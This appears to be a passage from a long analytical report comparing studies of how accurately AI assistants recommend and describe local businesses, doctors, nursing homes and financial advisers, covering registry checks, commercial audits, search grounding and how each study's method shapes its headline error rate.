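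Both results can be true, because a few famous brands may turn up in most answers about headphones while the rest of each list changes. Local trades rarely have such famous brands, so the wording of Empirank's queries, which the accounts do not give, may have strongly affected which 182 businesses it checked. ChatGPT's answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT's answers to a repeated query differed from each other about as much as they differed from those of Google's AI Overviews.

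For accuracy, the pages behind the answers matter more than the names in them. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Sielinski, who works at IQRush, studied how often AI search tools cite the same websites. He had ChatGPT write 200 queries for each of three topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) and sent them to OpenAI's search, Google's Gemini and Perplexity once a day for nine days. For running gear, he also sent all 200 queries every ten minutes for about four hours. The paper is inconsistent about whether these faster runs included Gemini, but this does not affect the daily results.

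When OpenAI's search answered the same query twice, the typical overlap between the cited websites was 0.33 to 0.40. Between 5% and 8% of the pairs of answers cited exactly the same sites, and 6% to 9% had no site in common. Sielinski also saved the text of the cited pages and found that most had not changed from one day to the next, so changes on the web do not explain the variation. The audited model relied mostly on third-party pages. If it had used a different directory on another day, it might have given Harrowgill a different founding date.

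Sielinski's data also show how a confidence interval based on a single run can mislead. On the first day, National Geographic's website received 3.2% of Gemini's citations on bird feeders, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 4.2%. On every later day its share was close to zero. The interval summarized the first day's answers fairly but was a very poor guide to the rest of the week. Empirank's range of 7% to 16% for the business-level rate has the same weakness, because it also comes from a single run.

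None of these studies checked whether the repeated answers were true, so they do not show that the error rate is unstable. The 11% could stay much the same while the errors move from one business to another. At one extreme, the same 20 businesses would have an incorrect claim in every run. At the other, each business would have an independent 11% chance in each run, and about 69% would have at least one incorrect claim after ten runs. The truth is probably in between, and Empirank could estimate where by asking the same questions again. Repetition would also give a clue to the cause, because a wrong founding date that appears in nine runs out of ten is likely to come from a source, while one that appears only once is more likely to be invented.

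Repetition also matters when agencies follow Empirank's advice, reported by PPC Land, to correct the sources of an error and then rerun the same prompts to see whether the answer changes. If an error appears in only half of all runs, one answer without it is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the agency would have seen such an answer half the time anyway. Five in a row would occur only about 3% of the time if the correction had no effect.

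### How Sostav.ru misplaced the errors

Sostav.ru's subheading placed most of the errors in "information about companies", the site's name for accreditation claims. This seems to be partly the result of a bad translation, which made a group of 26 claims sound like nearly everything in the audit. The Russian text also calls Empirank's claims *претензии*, a word for complaints or demands, and turns identity claims into complaints about the identification of a person. The translator, whether a person or a program, apparently worked without the study's definitions.

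The published figures do not support the subheading. Empirank attributed most of the 21 unconfirmed accreditation claims to missing evidence, so at most 10 of them were incorrect, fewer than half of the 24 errors. Accreditation claims could still have had more errors than any other group, which is what the Russian wording literally means, but none of the accounts breaks the errors down by group.

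Sostav.ru also set the subheading as the page's description, the text that search engines and social networks can show under a headline. People who see only that preview don't see the sentence about missing evidence, which is in the article's fourth paragraph.

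## What a check against official registers found

*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examined whether the doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms that AI models recommend exist and, if so, whether they have good records. Ibrahim and Zaki looked up every recommended name in an official American register, so they could detect invented businesses, which Empirank could not. Both are academics at New York University Abu Dhabi and do not sell optimization.

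### The models and the questions

Ibrahim and Zaki tested two OpenAI models. The first was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, which answered using only what it had learned in training. The second was gpt-5.6-terra, a mid-tier commercial model. They ran it once with web search off and once with it on, using the same prompts and settings, so the difference between the two runs shows the effect of search. They sent these queries on 21 August 2026, the same month Empirank collected its answers, though Empirank may have used a different model.

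The questions covered the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, from New York, with almost 20 million people, to areas of about 600,000. Each prompt named the area's main city. One wording asked for the best primary care doctor in Denver and the model's top three, and another asked which doctor the model would pick for a family member. gpt-5.6-terra received five wordings once each, or 2,010 prompts per run. gpt-oss-120b received nine wordings three times each, or 10,854 prompts.

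When asked simply for a doctor, the models often named a clinic or a health system, which can't be looked up in a register of individual clinicians. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore added a sentence asking for a numbered list with each doctor's full name and practice. They had also tried an instruction to name individual doctors only, but that raised the open-weight model's refusals from 22 of 108 answers to at least 61. In the main test, that model refused most requests for personal advice about doctors and nursing homes but never refused requests to list a few well-regarded ones.

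### How a name becomes a registry match

The register for doctors was a national file of clinicians from Medicare, the federal health insurance program that mainly covers older Americans. Medicare also publishes lists of 5,419 hospitals and 14,693 nursing homes, with star ratings for most. For advisory firms, Ibrahim and Zaki used the roster of 17,155 investment advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which shows whether each firm has disclosed misconduct.

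A small language model extracted the recommended names from each answer. On 150 answers labeled by humans, about 98% of the names it extracted were correct, and it found about 98% of the names it should have. A program then searched the register for each name. A match required the same name in the right state and in the main city of the area the prompt asked about. If a name fitted several entries, the program dropped it as ambiguous, which excluded very large brands such as Morgan Stanley.

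Ibrahim and Zaki also used a looser matching rule for hospitals, because people often shorten hospital names. For example, "UCLA Medical Center" could match the register's "Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center". Human checks showed that this rule worked well for hospitals, but most of the matches it produced for advisory firms and nursing homes were false, so they did not use it for those groups.

### What turning on search changed

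The table gives the share of names recommended by gpt-5.6-terra that had a registry match.

| Recommended provider | Without search | With search | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% | 47.5 to 58.4 points |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% | 33.9 to 42.8 points |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% | 1.7 to 6.7 points |
| Advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% | 2.9 to 12.2 points |

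Search made by far the largest difference for doctors and nursing homes. Without search, the open-weight model did even worse than gpt-5.6-terra. Only 4% of the doctors and 5 of the 9,081 nursing homes it recommended had a match. The unmatched homes often had formulaic names, such as the city's name followed by "Nursing & Rehabilitation Center".

Ibrahim and Zaki think this is because the web contains little about individual doctors and nursing homes but a lot about hospitals and large advisory firms, which a model can therefore recall better. This fits the results, but they did not measure web coverage, so they could not confirm it.

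ChatGPT will often use search when someone asks it for a doctor in Denver. The results without search matter more for apps that other companies build on the same models, where the developer decides whether to pay for search. The run without search cost $20, or about one cent per question, and the run with search cost $163, or about eight cents per question. Users may not notice when a developer leaves search off, since the answer is a fluent list of names either way. Search also increased how often gpt-5.6-terra named someone in response to doctor prompts, from 67% to 93%.

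### Matches that are only coincidences

If a model invents a "Dr. John Smith" in Houston, the name may match a real clinician by chance, because a city that size probably has one with that name. Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this by looking at the matched clinicians' specialties. All the doctor prompts were for primary care, which only 13.5% of clinicians in the Medicare file practise. Nearly all matches should be in primary care if the model recommends real primary care doctors, whereas matches to invented names should be spread across all specialties in roughly their usual proportions.

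Of the doctor names the open-weight model gave, 80% belonged to a clinician somewhere in the country, but when the researchers shuffled the first and last names at random, 69% of the new combinations did too. Among the model's matches, 11.4% were in primary care, which is about what chance would produce, so it recommended practically no real doctors.

gpt-5.6-terra did much better, with 79.9% of its matches in primary care without search and 97.9% with it. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that its matches without search were genuine doctors whom the model remembered, but some were probably coincidences too. Suppose that every genuine recommendation was a primary care doctor and that chance matches followed the national mix. If g is the genuine share of the matches, then g + 0.135 × (1 − g) = 0.799, which makes g about 77%. On that assumption, about 8% of the doctors recommended without search were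 genuine, not 10.8%. The same correction barely changes the result with search, which falls from 63.9% to about 62%.

The open-weight model's match rate for doctors fell from 7.7% in the largest third of metropolitan areas to 3.1% in the smallest third. This is probably because a large city has more clinicians who might share an invented name, not because the model knew more about doctors there. There is better evidence that a model knew more about large cities in the results for advisory firms. Without search, gpt-5.6-terra's match rate for these firms fell from 53.4% in the largest areas to 36.6% in the smallest, while with search the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Its match rates for doctors and hospitals without search were also lower in smaller areas, but less reliably.

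### Unmatched names that may be real

The hospital results show that a real business can go unmatched. Even with search, nearly half of the recommended hospitals had no match, and a model reading the web is unlikely to have invented that many hospitals in America's largest cities. The matching rule is a more likely cause. When names had to match exactly, only 35.8% of the hospitals matched, and a looser rule raised that to 52.5% for the same answers.

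Location explains a smaller part of the problem. A doctor in a suburb of Denver counted as unmatched because the check required a registered address in Denver itself. When Ibrahim and Zaki accepted addresses anywhere in the metropolitan area, the match rates with search rose by about four points each, to 67.8% for doctors and 75.5% for nursing homes.

Some real providers were not in the registers. Medicare's file covers only clinicians who take part in Medicare, which not all doctors do. Some of the unmatched "nursing homes" were assisted-living homes, which the nursing-home register does not cover. Small advisory firms often register with their state instead of the SEC, so a legitimate local firm could be missing from the SEC's roster. This may have lowered the match rate especially when the model used search, because search led it to recommend smaller firms.

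Ibrahim and Zaki took samples of the unmatched doctors' names and looked for them elsewhere in the national file. Without search, 46% of the sampled names belonged to a clinician in another city and 54% were not in the file. With search, the split was nearly the same, at 44% and 56%, but far fewer names were unmatched. Together with the match rates, these shares suggest that about 48% of the doctors recommended without search, and about 20% of those recommended with it, are not in the Medicare file.

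These figures are better estimates of how many doctors the model invented than the unmatched rates of 89% and 36%, but they could still be off. They could be too high if the model misspelled a real doctor's name or named a doctor who does not take part in Medicare, and too low if an invented name happens to belong to someone in Ohio.

### Whether the recommended providers have good records

Investment advisers must tell the SEC about events such as criminal convictions, regulatory sanctions and court injunctions. The table shows the share of matched firms with at least one such disclosure. It lists firms with more than 100 employees separately because larger firms have more people whose conduct could lead to a disclosure.

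| Firms | All sizes | More than 100 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by gpt-oss-120b | 39.4% | 64.0% |
| Recommended by gpt-5.6-terra without search | 18.3% | 31.5% |
| Recommended by gpt-5.6-terra with search | 1.7% | 8.8% |
| Everyone on the SEC roster | 5.1% | 22.6% |

Without search, both models recommended firms with disclosures more often than a random pick from the roster would. With search, gpt-5.6-terra recommended them less often. Ibrahim and Zaki suspect that fame explains much of this. Models learn more about firms that people often write about, and trouble with regulators brings a firm more coverage. Search shifted the recommendations towards smaller local firms, and the share of matches with more than 100 employees fell from 55% to 13%.

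The paper's abstract misleadingly puts the rate without search at 3.6 times the base rate "even after adjusting for firm size". The 3.6 is 18.3% divided by 5.1%, with no adjustment. Among firms with more than 100 employees, the ratio was only 1.4.

Repetition also inflates the 18.3%, because the model repeatedly recommended a few large firms with disclosures. When the researchers counted each firm once, the share with a disclosure was 9.0% without search and 2.4% with it, so the reversal was smaller but still there. The 18.3% is arguably more relevant to customers, who are more likely to see a firm that the model recommends often. Neither count separates serious crimes from minor sanctions or covers the roughly half of recommended firms that had no match.

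Search also led to recommendations of higher-rated nursing homes. The average home in these areas had 2.88 stars out of five from Medicare, while matched recommendations averaged 3.40 without search and 4.44 with it. Search made much less difference for hospitals. Those that gpt-5.6-terra recommended averaged 3.43 stars without search and 3.50 with it, close to the general average of 3.37. Medicare publishes quality scores for only some clinicians, so the audit could not tell whether search led to better doctors.

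The pages the model cited may help explain why its nursing-home results improved so much. With search on, 35.8% of the citations in nursing-home answers led to government sites, mostly Medicare's own comparison service, compared with 20.7% for advisory firms, 10.4% for hospitals and 0.3% for doctors. Only 1% of the answers about doctors cited any government source. The others relied on pages such as health systems' marketing and appointment-booking sites, so a patient who clicked a link to check a doctor would almost always reach a page meant to attract patients. Ibrahim and Zaki treat the connection between citations and quality as an association, since a citation does not show that the model chose a provider because of that page.

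### Restaurants

Restaurants have no national quality register, so Ibrahim and Zaki looked up the recommended restaurants in 13 metropolitan areas on Google Maps. They found 99.5% of those gpt-5.6-terra recommended with search and 96% of those it recommended without search. For the open-weight model, the figure was 70%. This supports the idea that models invent fewer businesses when the web has a lot of information about real ones.

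The researchers also compared the recommendations with a random sample of restaurants from city inspection lists. The typical restaurant in that sample had 357 reviews, and the average rating was 4.42 stars. With search, gpt-5.6-terra's picks had 2.9 times as many reviews but were rated only 0.11 stars higher. Without search, its picks had 3.6 times as many reviews, and the open-weight model's had 5.3 times as many. The models favoured well-known restaurants much more than highly rated ones. But Google Maps did too. The places it showed for generic searches had 4.8 times as many reviews as the typical restaurant.

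Models may still take ratings into account. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had seven models choose among five invented doctors whose details varied at random. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31 percentage points, more than cutting the fee from $190 to $90 did. So the tilt towards famous restaurants may come mostly from which names a model recalls or finds, before it compares ratings. However, six of the seven models were small open-weight ones, and choosing a doctor from five complete profiles is easier than finding a restaurant.

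### Earlier audits of surgeons

*Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons* (Parikh, Oca and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier check of recommended surgeons, which tested three chatbots in April 2023. The researchers excluded 38.3% of ChatGPT's suggestions, mostly because the surgeon worked in another city, but only 4.6% of those from Microsoft's Bing, which could search the web.

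Newer tools have produced much better results. *Identification of Board-Certified Plastic Surgeons Using Artificial Intelligence* (Gupta, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2026) found no invented surgeons among 1,000 names collected in March 2026 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. This conflicts less with the register audit than it seems to, because the methods differed. Gupta and colleagues asked for surgeons by state, not city, and looked each one up on the web, so a suburban address or a shortened name would not have counted against the model. Plastic surgeons also tend to advertise, which makes them easier to find than family doctors.

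### How this fits with Empirank's audit

Ibrahim and Zaki checked whether a named provider is real and has a sound record, while Empirank checked whether the sentences about a known business are true. An invented doctor counts as unmatched in the register audit but is not included in Empirank's audit. If a model recommends a real electrical firm and falsely says that NICEIC has approved it, Empirank could count an incorrect claim, but a register audit would record a match. Ibrahim and Zaki did not check addresses, opening hours or anything else the models wrote about a provider.

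Empirank's claim-level rate of 1.9% is therefore compatible with 36% of recommended doctors having no registry match. The two problems can also add up. Suppose a search-enabled model recommends 100 doctors and 64 have a match. If Empirank's business-level rate of 11% applied to those 64, about seven of their descriptions would contain a claim that the evidence contradicts, leaving 57 with a match and no known error. This is only an illustration, because Empirank's rate may not apply to American doctors.

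A very small study found correct and incorrect details in the same answers. Gazan, Emrich and colleagues (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Direct Patients Towards a Complaint-Specific Provider?*, described common complaints such as back pain to three models and asked which local doctor to see. All 17 doctors that ChatGPT named were real and suitable, so a check of the names alone would have missed that three of the nine phone numbers it gave were wrong.

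A provider's absence from an official register is also stronger evidence that something is wrong than Empirank's failure to find support for a claim. A register is supposed to list everyone in a defined group, whereas an unsupported claim may just be undocumented. This comparison assumes that the provider belongs to that group and that the matching rule can handle variations in its name.

Registers could also settle some of the accreditation claims that Empirank could not. Gupta and colleagues asked for board-certified surgeons, looked up all 1,000 in the certifying board's directory, and found that 7.5% did not have that certification. Many of these were ear, nose and throat surgeons with a different certificate, so a patient could easily have missed the difference.

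## Why other commercial studies report different error rates

Commercial studies variously report that AI assistants give a wrong answer about a business 3% of the time, get 9% of facts wrong, or get something wrong about nearly half of all businesses. Much of this spread comes from how each firm set up its count. All of these firms also sell products or services that an error rate helps them market.

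### The firms and their interests

The largest of these studies, SOCi's *The 2026 Local Visibility Index* (2026), covers about 350,000 US locations of 2,751 chains. SOCi sells marketing software to chains, and it advises those in the study to clean up the listings that assistants read.

Insites' *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?* reports on 10,000 US businesses from the firm's own audit platform. Marketing agencies use that platform to win clients, so the sample may lean towards businesses that an agency thought needed help. VOYGR, which has its own verification tool to promote, checked the places that four models suggested in more than 50 cities.

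Searchable sells a product that tracks what AI assistants say about a brand. For Searchable's *The AI brand misinformation report*, employees of 1,704 brands used that product to mark statements about their own company as true or false. The agency Seer Interactive studied only itself in *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* (2026).

A commercial interest can influence which number a company puts in the headline without making that number wrong. In the press release *New Study of 10,000 Local Businesses Reveals What AI Actually Uses* (2026), Insites wrote that AI had accurate details for only 55% of businesses and was "actively hallucinating information about the rest". But Insites' own article uses the term "likely hallucination" only for the 1.68% of ChatGPT results in which no detail matched.

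| Study | Sample | Systems and date | What counted as an error | Judge and yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirank | 1,257 claims about 182 recommended businesses | One OpenAI model with search, August 2026 | A claim that the evidence contradicted | AI agents did quality control; web evidence | 1.9% of claims, 11.0% of businesses |
| SOCi | About 350,000 US locations | ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini; published January 2026 | Profile information that differed from Google's | Judge not stated; Google Maps | 68.3%, 68.0% and 100% accurate |
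| Insites | 10,000 US local businesses | ChatGPT and Perplexity; published May 2026 | Any detail that differed from Google's | Insites' audit; Google Business Profile | All details matched for 55.6% and 48.1% |
| VOYGR | 345 prompts | GPT-5.2 and three rivals with search, February–March 2026 | A place that was invented, closed for good or elsewhere | Gemini; Google Search and Maps | GPT-5.2 scored 92% for accuracy |
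| Searchable | 32,556 facts about 1,704 brands | Mostly ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI Overviews, to 29 July 2026 | A fact that was outdated, invented or about another brand | The brand's employees; their own knowledge | 9.2% of facts false (8.1% for ChatGPT) |
| Seer Interactive | 28,123 answers about one agency | Six assistants, 1 May–9 June 2026 | An outdated or wrong answer | Judge not stated; Seer's own list of facts | 2.8% inaccurate, 31.2% no answer |

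### A phone number, a profile or a sentence

Insites counted a business as accurate only if every detail matched. In ChatGPT's answers, the phone number differed from Google's for 30.1% of businesses, the website for 15.6% and the name for 6.4%. These rates average about 17%, but 44% of businesses had at least one mismatch.

Some of the mismatched phone numbers were correct. Many firms rent call-tracking numbers, which forward to the firm's real line and show which advert a call came from. If Harrowgill Electrical prints such a number in a directory, calls to it will reach the firm, but the number won't match its Google listing. Insites acknowledges this problem without estimating its size. If Insites compared only phone numbers, websites and names, leaving out phone numbers would cut the share of businesses with a mismatch from 44% to at most 22%.

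SOCi's 68% is harder to interpret. Its table labels the figure "% Profiles Accurate", which suggests that 68% of profiles were entirely right, but its text describes contact information as 68% accurate, which could mean that 68% of individual details were right. If each profile had five details that were right or wrong independently, the first reading would imply that each detail was right about 93% of the time, and the second that about 15% of profiles were entirely right.

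For an earlier study, *The Factors Driving AI Visibility*, SOCi requested each location's name, address, phone number, hours, website, star rating and number of reviews, and found ChatGPT 65.5% accurate. A model is very unlikely to give the exact number of reviews for two-thirds of 350,000 locations, so SOCi probably allowed some tolerance, left review counts out of the score or scored each detail separately.

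VOYGR's 92% for GPT-5.2 is a points score, not a share of places. A place that doesn't exist, has closed for good or is in the wrong neighbourhood scores zero and counts double in the total. If 4 of 100 places failed like this and the other 96 earned full marks, the score would be 96 out of 104, or 92%. VOYGR nevertheless writes that GPT-5.2 recommends such a place 8% of the time. That rate can't be worked out from the score alone, since Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 92% and VOYGR puts its rate of these failures at 1.6%.

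Seer counted each inaccurate answer, so one outdated fact could produce hundreds of errors. The assistants it tested said 223 times that Seer had an office in San Diego, though it had closed that office. They also credited Seer 109 times with services it doesn't offer and got its headcount wrong 85 times. These three problems account for about half of the roughly 790 inaccurate answers, so Seer's 2.8% error rate depends heavily on how many of its 1,562 prompts happened to touch on offices, services and staff.

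The sentences in Empirank's audit also include claims that are harder to get wrong than a phone number. A phone number is useless if one digit is wrong, but "serves Headingley and nearby areas" is true of almost any electrician in that part of Leeds.

### Google's listing as the yardstick

SOCi found Gemini 100% accurate, but noted beside that figure that Gemini draws on Google Maps, "which was our source of truth for profile accuracy". *Grounding with Google Maps* (Harrison and Fortin, 2025) announced that developers could connect Gemini to Maps data on more than 250 million places, and Google's documentation says the model uses that data when a question is about a location.

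Gemini's 100% accuracy score shows only that it copied Google's information faithfully. If Google listed the wrong closing time for Harrowgill, Gemini would be scored as accurate for repeating it, and ChatGPT would be scored as inaccurate for giving the right time from Harrowgill's website. Search Engine Land's *AI local visibility is up to 30x harder than ranking in Google* mentions that Gemini draws on Google Maps but not that SOCi also used Google Maps to check the answers.

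ChatGPT may get business details from a supplier whose listings differ from Google's. Fisher (2026), in *ChatGPT's Local Results Aren't Coming From Foursquare (And Probably Never Really Were)*, examined the business cards in ChatGPT's answers to 2,879 American local queries in August. The cards came with links to Yelp in 95.8% of runs and links to Google in 4.6%. Fisher's agency manages Google profiles, so this finding was inconvenient for its business. If Yelp and Google list different phone numbers and ChatGPT gives Yelp's, a study that checks answers against Google will count an error even if Yelp's number is correct.

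The Dubai records from early July carried Google's identifiers instead, so the supplier may vary by country or may have changed. SOCi, Insites and VOYGR finished their counts before 23 July, when Axios reported Yelp's deal with OpenAI. Repeating their tests now could produce quite different figures for ChatGPT.

Gemini's lead mostly disappears in studies that measure errors differently. Searchable asked three assistants more than 72,000 questions about British high street shops and checked the answers against what it calls each retailer's verified information. According to Retail Focus' *Nearly two-thirds of UK high street retailers suffer from AI chatbot inaccuracies*, 4% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, compared with 5% of Gemini's and 10% of Perplexity's. In Seer's study of answers about itself, 1.3% of ChatGPT's answers and 4.3% of Gemini's were wrong.

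Gemini's advantage with phone numbers seems to be real, however. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* compared the phone numbers that seven models gave for brands with those on the brands' customer service pages. Gemini's numbers matched most often, at 89% of the time, and ChatGPT's least often, at 68%.

VOYGR used Gemini, with access to Google Search and Maps, as its judge even though Gemini was one of the four systems it was testing. It chose Gemini because no other provider offered live Maps data. But Google's tools failed so often that VOYGR set up retries that switched them off one by one, and it admits that some evaluations ran without the search verification it wanted. In those cases, Gemini may have relied on its training data to judge whether a place existed.

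Insites defends Google's listings as the closest thing to an owner-verified record, and it is hard to think of a better source for 10,000 businesses. It also concedes that many small firms don't keep their listings up to date. Insites is now preparing a quarterly edition that covers seven assistants, three of them Google's. If it still judges answers against Google's listings, those three will have an advantage.

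### The owner's word

Searchable checks claims about a company against what its employees know. Employees know whether their firm holds a certificate even if no web page mentions it, so they can settle claims that Empirank had to label unsupported. This helps explain why Searchable's error rate, 9.2% of facts, is almost five times Empirank's.

Searchable's employees marked only 3.4% of facts about awards and certifications as false, the lowest rate among ten types of fact, whereas Empirank could confirm only 19% of accreditation claims. Most of the credentials that Empirank couldn't confirm may have been real but undocumented, which would explain the difference.

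The two studies are not a close match, though. Searchable's brands include software and AI companies as well as small local firms. Employees also have little reason to reject a false claim that their firm won an award, and some reason to reject an accurate report that it charges too much. Pricing had the highest rate of facts marked false, at 13.5%. Searchable also counts outdated facts as false, which could raise the rate for pricing because prices change often.

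Searchable's results for firms with up to 50 employees also depend heavily on whether the rate is calculated per fact or per firm. Employees marked 9.4% of the facts about these firms as false, but 78% of the firms that reviewed at least 20 facts found at least one false fact. If errors were spread randomly at the 9.4% rate, about 86% of firms checking exactly 20 facts would find one, as would about half of firms checking seven, which is roughly the number of claims in an Empirank recommendation. The 78% is below the 86% expected, so the errors were probably concentrated in some firms.

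### When the assistant gives no answer

The six assistants Seer tested answered accurately 66% of the time, or 95.9% excluding cases it scored as "no answer". Seer treats those cases as neutral because it considers declining to answer neither right nor wrong.

Which assistant looks best depends on whether they are ranked by overall accuracy or by share of wrong answers. Claude, made by Anthropic, gave no answer 46.3% of the time, often suggesting that the user check Seer's website. That put it last for overall accuracy, at 52.6%, but it had the lowest share of wrong answers, at 1.1%.

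Most of the missing answers came from prompts that compared Seer with other agencies, where the rate was 80.3%. At least some of those seem to have been full answers that left Seer out. When Seer asked about digital marketing agencies headquartered in Philadelphia, it got a long list that omitted Seer, which someone looking for an agency would not have considered a refusal.

The headline error rate in Seer's phone test probably also counts missing answers. The models gave a number for 91% of prompts, and Seer reports that 64% matched, for an error rate of 36%. But the least accurate of the seven models matched 68% of the time, and an average can't be lower than every score in it. The most likely explanation is that the 64% covers all prompts, while the models' individual scores cover only the numbers they gave. In that case, about 30% of the numbers given were wrong, and the 36% also includes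 the 9% of prompts that got no number. Stan Ventures' *AI Search Gets Phone Numbers Wrong 36% of the Time* (2025) repeated the 36% as the rate of incorrect numbers.

A London test by Searchable was much stricter about missing information. It collected 13,365 answers about 165 businesses from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, then compared them with LinkedIn profiles and Companies House, Britain's official company register. Lagonsin (2026), in *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests*, reports that the assistants described 93% of the businesses inaccurately. Searchable counted an answer as inaccurate if it contained something false, left out a large share of a firm's services, or failed to find a fact that was on record. Search Engine Journal's *AI Answers About Your Locations Are Often Wrong* describes the result more carefully, as 93% of the businesses having at least one basic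 fact "wrong or missing".

Searchable's test collected an average of 81 answers per business, and half of the small and medium-sized firms had at least one false fact in the answers about them. The rates per question were much lower, with 11% of questions about these firms producing false or missing information on key facts and 5% classed by Searchable as fabrication.

### Recommended, or asked about by name

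Empirank checked only businesses that the model had recommended. SOCi and Insites asked about every business in their samples by name, including many that an assistant would never suggest. SOCi found only 1.2% of its locations among ChatGPT's first five recommendations, so its 68% figure mostly describes branches that ChatGPT would not have brought up. Insites' *The AI visibility benchmark* found that ChatGPT did not recommend 40.9% of its businesses in any of five test queries.

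A request for a full profile also makes mistakes harder to avoid. A model that recommends Harrowgill can omit the phone number if it hasn't found one, but a model asked for the number has to say it's missing or guess. In SOCi's test, ChatGPT rarely left information out, and its profiles were 99.9% complete but only 68.3% accurate. Perplexity's were 78.1% complete and about as accurate.

Questions about a named business are not always harder for models than requests to find one. In VOYGR's benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 94.7 out of 100 on requests for details of a place and 86.9 on requests to find places. But these scores also depend on how well the answers meet the user's wishes. For example, every model did badly when asked for an affordable rooftop bar in Gangnam, an expensive district of Seoul. The bars they named were real, but about half were champagne lounges with $30 cocktails.

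Insites offers some evidence that recommended businesses are easier to describe accurately. The businesses that ChatGPT and Perplexity recommended most had an average of 304 Google reviews, compared with 118 for those they recommended least, and Insites lists reviews and a complete Google profile among the factors associated with accurate descriptions. Part of that association may come from using Google profiles to judge accuracy, because a correct answer is more likely to match a profile that the owner keeps up to date.

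## Where wrong and unverifiable claims come from

Suppose a search-enabled model writes that Harrowgill Electrical has traded since 1998, but the company register gives 2011. The error could have several causes. A directory page may give 1998, perhaps because someone typed it in wrongly. The page may say only that the owner qualified as an electrician in 1998, and the model misread this or merged it with a sentence from another page. The date may belong to a different Harrowgill Electrical, in Bradford. Or the model may have found no date and generated one from patterns it learned in training.

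The available accounts of Empirank's audit do not give a cause for any of the 24 incorrect claims it found. The wording of a claim does not show whether a page the model read gave the wrong year, gave the right one, described another firm or gave no year at all. To find out, a checker would need the list of pages the model read, which OpenAI offers to developers. The accounts do not mention whether Empirank saved that list, so the evidence on causes has to come from other studies.

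### How many claims have a source

The best evidence from real use comes from Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested their chat histories under European data-protection law and donated them. The 171,264 conversations included records of the assistants' searches, the pages returned and the links the answers cited.

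The researchers also sent 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT conversations to one model from each company through its developer interface. An AI judge scored the answers for factuality from 1 to 5. When a model used search, the researchers ran the same prompt again with search turned off.

| Model | Prompts it searched for | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it did not search for |
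|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search made answers more factual for three of the models. It made answers from Claude, which searched most, slightly less factual but more complete. The scores in the last column are high because the models mostly skipped the search for questions they could answer well without one, so these scores are not evidence that searching does harm.

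Half of the 1,000 messages had triggered a search when people first sent them to ChatGPT, yet GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for only 140 of them. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, ran one for 634. When the researchers gave o4-mini the newer model's instructions on when to search, the number fell to 478, so the instructions explain only part of the gap. Skipped searches are one possible reason why 12 of the businesses in Empirank's audit came without a citation.

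Amani and colleagues then split the answers into single claims and looked for text that backed each one. The citation directly after a claim backed 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the assistant and the setting. Other links in the same answer backed some of the rest. Pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite backed 14% to 53%. The highest figure is probably for Grok, which cited fewer than 2% of the pages its searches returned in the donated conversations. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no source in any of these pages, and the researchers think the models probably wrote them from memory.

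The next table gives the average factuality of the claims in each group. Scores are safer to compare within a row than between rows, because the researchers seem to have used a different judge for each company's assistant.

| Answers from | Backed by the citation after the claim | Backed by another citation | Backed only by an uncited search result | No source found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, donated | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
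| Claude, donated | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok, donated | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek, donated | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| GPT-5.3-chat, replayed | 3.47 | 3.07 | 2.88 | 2.60 |

Claims without a source scored lowest in every row, although the margin for Claude's donated answers could be due to chance. Claims based on an uncited page scored nearly as well as cited ones in the donated ChatGPT answers, but noticeably worse in the GPT-5.3-chat replays.

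Invented links were rare. About 2% of the search results that ChatGPT cited led to a missing page with no copy in the Internet Archive, which the researchers took as a sign that the page had never existed.

### What this suggests about Empirank's unsupported claims

Some of the 479 claims Empirank could not support may rest on pages the model read but did not cite. The checkers could have missed this evidence if they began with the cited pages. Other claims probably came from the model's memory, and the low scores in the last column are a reason to trust those less. If 20% of Empirank's 1,257 claims had no source, that would be about 250 claims, or roughly half of the 479.

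That estimate is loose because the two studies measured different things. Amani and colleagues checked whether the pages from the model's own search supported a claim, while Empirank checked whether the evidence its agents reviewed did. The model can write a claim from memory that is easy to confirm elsewhere, or copy one from a page that has since changed, which can make the claim impossible to confirm. The donated conversations also covered all kinds of topics, including programming and health, and Amani and colleagues give no separate results for local businesses.

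The average factuality score of 2.84 out of 5 does not convert into a share of false claims. The judge looked for evidence on the web, so low scores may again partly reflect missing evidence. The judge's factuality scores for whole answers came within one point of the typical human score in only 67% of 30 samples, which is a weak result on a five-point scale. The separate judgments about whether a page backed a claim were better, agreeing with people 93% of the time.

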